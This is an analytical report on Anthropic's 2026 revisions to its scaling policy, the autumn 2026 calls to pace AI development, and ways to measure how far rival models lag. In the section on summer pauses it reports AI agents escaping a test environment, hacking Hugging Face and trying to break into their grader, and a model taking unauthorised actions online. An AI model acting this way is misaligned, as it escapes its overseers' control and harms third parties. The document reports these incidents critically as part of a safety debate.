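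Williams and Freund report another justification for the rewrite, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The timing suggests that Anthropic was already facing this problem. Under the old rules, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, according to the change notes on its website, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

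That looks bad, but Anthropic still did at least some of the work despite the uncertainty. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than the previous Opus, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic did keep some unilateral commitments in version 3.0, including one to maintain safeguards at least as strong as those it already had against chemical and biological weapons. It moved its promises to delay into Appendix A, where they depend on competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. The appendix has three scenarios:

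- *Anthropic in the lead.* Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
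- *General upleveling.* Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for about the same effort or less. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Waiting makes sense when nobody else is close, because the first section's inequality then most clearly favours keeping a commitment. The difficulty is the standard of proof. The table compares what Anthropic promised to do if its safeguards fell short.

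| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Delay | No promise to delay |
| One has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its own safeguards, and would press for regulation | No promise to delay |
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
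| Strong evidence that all those with such a model are safe | Delay | Delay until it matches them |

Anthropic used to delay by default and needed a reason to go ahead. Now it goes ahead unless there is evidence that it must stop, so a lack of evidence favours going ahead. Under the first scenario, Anthropic needs clear evidence to start a delay but can end it just by changing its belief. One careless competitor close to the frontier, the highest level of capability reached so far, is enough to cancel both promises to delay, even if all the others are careful.

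In the first section's invented example, dropping a commitment could not be worthwhile if the rival's chance of winning was below one in three. A company that estimated the chance at one in four would hardly have clear evidence that no rival was coming, so Appendix A would allow it to proceed when it should wait.

Good evidence about rivals is also scarce. AI companies have stopped publishing the size and training methods of their models, and Anthropic would have to show that nobody has a nearly finished secret project. American analysts had the same difficulty ruling out hidden Soviet missiles. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

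In April 2026, after readers had questioned the wording, Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the appendix did not cover. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases to make its models safer. Anthropic said, correctly, that this had been true all along and did not significantly change the policy. A company is always free to pause, and outsiders can't check whether it has strongly considered doing so. Anthropic did use this freedom in November, when it delayed its next model by six weeks, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

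### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy when OpenAI was looking for donors, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. He had also helped invent such policies in 2023 with the nonprofit evaluator METR. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explained that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions", requirements that would push a company to work urgently on reducing risks. He accepted that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from what he called implied commitments to pause. But he thought that adequate regulation looked unlikely and that some of the higher security standards were out of anyone's reach.

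A requirement that nobody can meet does not force much useful work, because people are more likely to reinterpret it or argue that it does not apply yet. This is the best part of the defence, but it justifies replacing the impossible requirements, not necessarily the default of waiting. Anthropic's own account of the third safety level also complicates the defence. The company had hoped to make safeguards a condition of launching new models, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. The goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, have no such condition, and Anthropic calls them public goals "rather than hard commitments".

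Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably after studying it more closely. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a dramatic and costly signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will get less attention, but they had never thought a pause very likely. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping it, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the total risk even when that was untrue.

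Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's, though it must now meet some conditions, described below. It could instead have kept delay as the default and required itself to publish its evidence about rivals before using the exception. That would have acknowledged competitive pressure just as honestly without shifting the burden of proof.

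Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. They worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return.

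The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw this mainly as a matter of trust. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promise, but he thought it had broken commitments that people relied on and had made future cooperation between laboratories and governments harder. By October he was still calling Anthropic "a frustrating company". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands taken at substantial cost, and describes its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

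His criticism challenges a central part of Anthropic's argument, because trust helps solve collective action problems. Anthropic's defenders can answer that conditional promises are a normal way to build cooperation, and that "we will if you will" is easier to believe than a promise to fall behind alone. That is true if each company can see what the other is doing and one is willing to act first. But DeepMind had also said that its precautions might depend on other companies', so both could sincerely prefer a safer industry and still keep waiting for the other to act.

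Anthropic may also have overstated what it would lose by pausing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, describes the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for the others. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that fell behind during a pause would therefore lose only some of its influence, and might slow its rivals a little.

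### What Anthropic offered in return

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and defends going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and how this affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

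This comes close to requiring Anthropic to show its evidence before relying on an urgency claim. OpenAI had no such duty when it told California that it needed to keep up with better-funded companies. But the requirement takes effect only after Anthropic itself concludes that the industry's risk is high, and Anthropic can withhold trade secrets from the public version.

Anthropic had launched the roadmap's planned projects on unusually strong security by April 2026. In October it completed another goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it had paid to look for weaknesses between April and September. This is modest evidence that goals can work without the threat of a pause, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could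 achieve and assesses its own progress.

Outside review could correct for that, but version 3.0 requires it only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic arranged some reviews before it had to, including one that METR published in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and redacted nothing. Under the policy's rules for a full review, a reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism, so the veto made this arrangement weaker than the one Anthropic had promised for more dangerous models.

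The following month, METR completed a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using extensive private data. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition had been the reason for giving up the promise to pause, and now it also limited the openness that Anthropic had offered in exchange. The reason may be sincere, since a developer that fears a race has grounds not to speed up its competitors. But the redactions also make it harder for competitors to tell how safe Anthropic is, which a competitor with a clause like Appendix A would need to know before committing to match Anthropic.

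### Revisions before and after

Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. In the change notes, the company cited competition as a main reason only for version 3.0.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed list of tests | Frequent deadlines led to hurried testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
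| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | They add little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; Appendix A, Risk Reports and roadmap | Collective action, unclear thresholds, politics |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; freedom to pause stated | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the notes |
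| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To match the real danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; at least 200 employees, not all regular staff, see unredacted reports | The threshold was hard to define; some information was too sensitive |

Several of these changes also loosened the policy's requirements, and Anthropic justified them without mentioning a rival. It removed the requirement to guard against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first applied the third level's safeguards. The changes that gave the trust more power over outside reviews made the policy stricter.

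The revisions to the research threshold matter most for Appendix A, because since version 3.4 a "highly capable" model has meant one that crosses it. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' usual progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective each year, they would have to make it about 81 times more effective in a year. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

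Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than double. METR calculated 1.97 times from the figures in the private version, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The evaluators agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

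On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. As Zinner notes, it did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is cautious, because test results show faster progress only after it has happened.

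The disclosure probably brings Appendix A close to applying, since the appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Whether Anthropic must delay would then depend on its rivals. One promise to delay requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which Anthropic would struggle to produce while OpenAI and Google compete closely with it. The other promise requires strong evidence that every such competitor is safe. The appendix may therefore require no delay at the level of capability for which Anthropic wrote it.

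Some of Anthropic's other plans for this threshold do not depend on competitors. It intends to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage by people or AI systems. It must also send any heavily redacted Risk Report on a highly capable model to an outside reviewer. In October it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

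## Autumn 2026: calls to slow down and a delayed model

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, arguing that a company that stopped alone would let less careful companies set the pace. By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway, and Anthropic had postponed its next model.

### The summer pauses

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic also had incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

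That month employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The employees expected AI progress to accelerate once AI could do AI research, and wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

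Each company then slowed part of its own work without waiting for such tools. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Some people in the industry thought the employees' statement had prompted the pauses.

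Anthropic did not disclose its pause until 1 September, so no competitor could have paused in response to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. Amodei had previously argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

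Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the urgency claims in earlier sections gave no such dates for the danger from a rival.

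Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, so the extra time would have had little use. Current models were different, and he thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
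2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. That step lets outsiders check a company's conduct but does not slow the company down. Amodei relied on the second and third steps to slow progress, and those need other companies or governments to agree. So in September he was still following the reasoning of the February policy, though he now wanted the collective action soon.

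The second step also has a legal obstacle, since competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wanted a waiver, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). He preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model able to escape common test environments would need its alignment certified before release. For the third step, he listed four possible agreements with China. He thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible and a full pause was unlikely soon.

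### How competitors answered

The heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said that putting more weight on safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Musk, whose company SpaceX now included xAI, also backed the call. According to Parekh, so did Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Nadella at Microsoft. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which earns more when AI companies build faster, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

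Altman's promise on evaluators was the most concrete of these answers. A company that endorses a coordinated slowdown gives up very little until somebody organises one, because no company has to act before the others do.

Amodei's motives also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was about to go public. An industry-wide slowdown would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, so the company had a commercial reason to want one. But OpenAI and Google, which had less reason to protect that lead, also supported the idea.

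### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Amodei, Musk, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed for their companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

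- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into regulation.

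Six competitors made the same promise on the same day, so none of them had to go first. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, which may be why Huang could sign. Trump also backed building more data centres that day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. And the auditors report to each company's own board, so a signatory has no obvious way to check whether the others are keeping their word. Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, since a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year.

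### The November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. This time he announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters someone would need to steal to copy it. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January.

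Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety work from the teams that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas 2026).

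Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Leaders usually say that competitors are close to explain why they can't keep a commitment, but Amodei said it to show how much Anthropic was giving up.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic had not published its original schedule, so only someone with access to its internal plans could settle the question.

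### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which can estimate how much a given policy would delay a milestone.

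The estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic delays one training run but continues its research, running smaller experiments and looking for better methods. A run that starts in January can then use whatever its researchers have found since November, and should produce a better model than the November run would have. On this estimate, Anthropic eventually recovers about 95% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate slightly understates the delay.

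The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to every new model, including those that would speed up research the most. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately, with superintelligence as the milestone. They explain that even a long wait causes only a limited delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

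| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| | AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
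| | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

These are medians from one uncertain model, and the estimates for the waits assume that developers apply them throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Even so, 126 days is about a third of a year, and Amodei had said that "a year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

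The estimates measure only how much later capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic does with the time. If it spends six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that could reduce the danger a good deal even if the model is just as powerful when it arrives. The added security would also help Anthropic compete by protecting its lead, since a thief would get the benefit of the training without paying for it.

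### Can one company usefully hold back?

Anthropic's February argument was about a company that stops while careless rivals continue, but its decision in the autumn shows that a leading company can withstand a small delay. Appendix A of its safety policy probably did not require it to wait, because it had not shown that its rivals were far behind, but it waited anyway. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

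However, the delay was too small to be a hard test. If Anthropic loses only two or three days of progress, its lead shrinks by only that much, although customers may have to wait longer for a new product. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, which is hard to reconcile with the forecasters' estimate. If the forecasters are right, the episode provides little evidence about what would happen to a company that paused for six months.

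The inequality from the first section helps to separate the two cases. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough estimates of an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if anyone else does. That makes *D*, the risk if Anthropic finishes first without extra caution, 20%, and *R*, the risk if a rival finishes first, 40%. On these numbers, stopping for good is a bad choice if it guarantees that a rival wins. Suppose instead that a short delay cuts Anthropic's own risk from 20% to 19%, and that a rival would have a 50% chance of finishing first without the delay. The delay is then worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance by more than about 2.4 percentage points, which a delay of a few days would hardly do. So even if a company is right that it can't stop alone, it may be wrong that it can't wait six weeks alone.

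Holding back could also be useful if competitors copy it, as Amodei hopes they will in his "race to the top". He stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

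The autumn offers some support for this. Altman matched the commitment on evaluators within a day. But by 5 December, five days after Amodei announced the training delay, there was no public sign that a competitor had postponed a training run in response, though that is too short a time to conclude much. A practice like letting in evaluators is also easier to copy than a delay, because it doesn't give customers a reason to go elsewhere.

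Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so pulling competitors up to them does not make up for the added speed. Amodei admits the added speed, but replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is evidence of good faith, but it isn't evidence that the field as a whole is safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

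### The lead over China

Amodei still rejected a full stop in November. He called it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had made the same case in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, arguing that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid wasting it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei had not explained which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect the size of *R*, which the whole argument for keeping ahead depends on.

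According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in September that pacing among democracies could go only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allowed. By his figures, that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is enough for a six-week delay but not for the extra year or two he hoped for, unless the lead grows or China slows down too. Amodei wants to pursue both, through tighter controls on chip exports and talks on safety. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to hold back China's progress to get a mutual one.

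Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race whatever it was offered, the group would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback also depends on a competitor's progress, and following it would require a good estimate of how far behind China was.

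## How to check a claim that a rival is close

Anthropic's Appendix A and the AI Futures Project's fallback plan both depend on knowing how far behind a rival is. Few of the leaders in earlier sections who called a rival close gave a date, a probability and a source, so it was hard to say later whether they had been right. A better procedure has six steps:

1. Write the claim as a dated forecast that names the rival, the capability and the probability.
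2. List the evidence the speaker has at that moment, and what would change the speaker's mind.
3. Measure the gap, preferably in several ways.
4. Ask whether the proposed change would close the gap, and how many weeks it would save.
5. Look for cheaper remedies that would save as much time without loosening a commitment.
6. On the date in the forecast, record what happened and score the speaker.

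The first step is to fix the wording of the claim, because someone who has already seen the measurements can choose a version that fits them. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched a model called Kimi K3, and analysts said it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). That could mean that the gap would start to shrink within weeks, or that it would shrink to a few weeks. Neither version can be proved wrong, because any length of time can be measured in weeks. A testable forecast would be: "There is a 60% chance that, by 31 August 2026, a publicly available Chinese model will match the best American model's 1 August score on a named index."

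Listing the expected evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away evidence against a forecast. In 1958, American analysts kept their predicted date for the first Soviet missiles even after the test launches had stopped. That would have been harder if they had written down beforehand how many launches they expected by each month.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 80% and is right about three averages 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. One forecast is too little to judge someone by, so organisations need to keep the record for years. They should also score the people who say a rival is far away, since American officials badly overestimated how long the Soviet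 Union would take to build its first atomic bomb.

### Turning scores into months

The third step is the hardest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simple method for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It compares the day a model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

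On this index, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because time had passed without any change to the model. But people could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and counting to that date makes the lag 52 days. All three figures are correct, so an advocate can pick whichever suits the argument.

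Another method estimates a rival's lag by dividing the difference in ability by the speed at which the leader is improving. METR measures ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, or 5.5 × log₂(1.74), which is about 4.4 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a doubling time of about four months for software tasks, which would reduce the lag to about 3.2 months.

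Gaps stated in percentages or points are even easier to misread. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). To convert these figures into months, a reader needs to know how fast the leader's score is rising, and the last few percent of a test may be the hardest to gain.

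Such gaps also reopen quickly. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The firm estimated that releasing the weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 (cited by the Chinese commentator 佘, 2026, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). By 4 December the model was again 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), presumably because American companies had released better ones. Someone who measured the gap only on the day a rival launched a model would nearly always find it small.

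Averages over many releases avoid this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The margins of error are wide, though. Epoch AI put Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6 points, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, to above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so the gap between two of them is less uncertain than this suggests, but the four-month figure is still approximate.

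A follower can also appear to catch up on a benchmark only because the leader is near 100% and has little room to improve. SemiAnalysis compared models on sets of tests typical of each period and gave the best one a score of 100. In December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 appeared nearly tied with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5, but OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 three months earlier.

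### Public and private tests

Scores on a public test can be inflated, either because developers trained for it deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

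CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used unpublished questions. It assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the answers. This let it compare models across tests of different difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much larger on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

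Open models in general show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. An obvious explanation is that developers tuned the models for the public tests, but the private tests may also measure different skills.

The table lists the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, published in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies the look-back method to the Intelligence Index.

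| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A long attack on a simulated company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

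In the spring of 2026, a person could cite a gap of two months to argue that China was close, or a gap of eight months to argue that it was not.

Independent tests also have limits. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI evaluates Chinese models on instructions from President Trump's AI Action Plan and is part of an agency that aims to advance American leadership in AI, so it may have an interest in finding Chinese models weak. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good safeguard against this bias, and CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

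A developer's general ability can differ greatly from its ability in one dangerous field. Kimi K3's benchmark results in July suggested that it had caught up with the American frontier. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the best American models did so in about 20. K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the developers can build rather than what the public can use.

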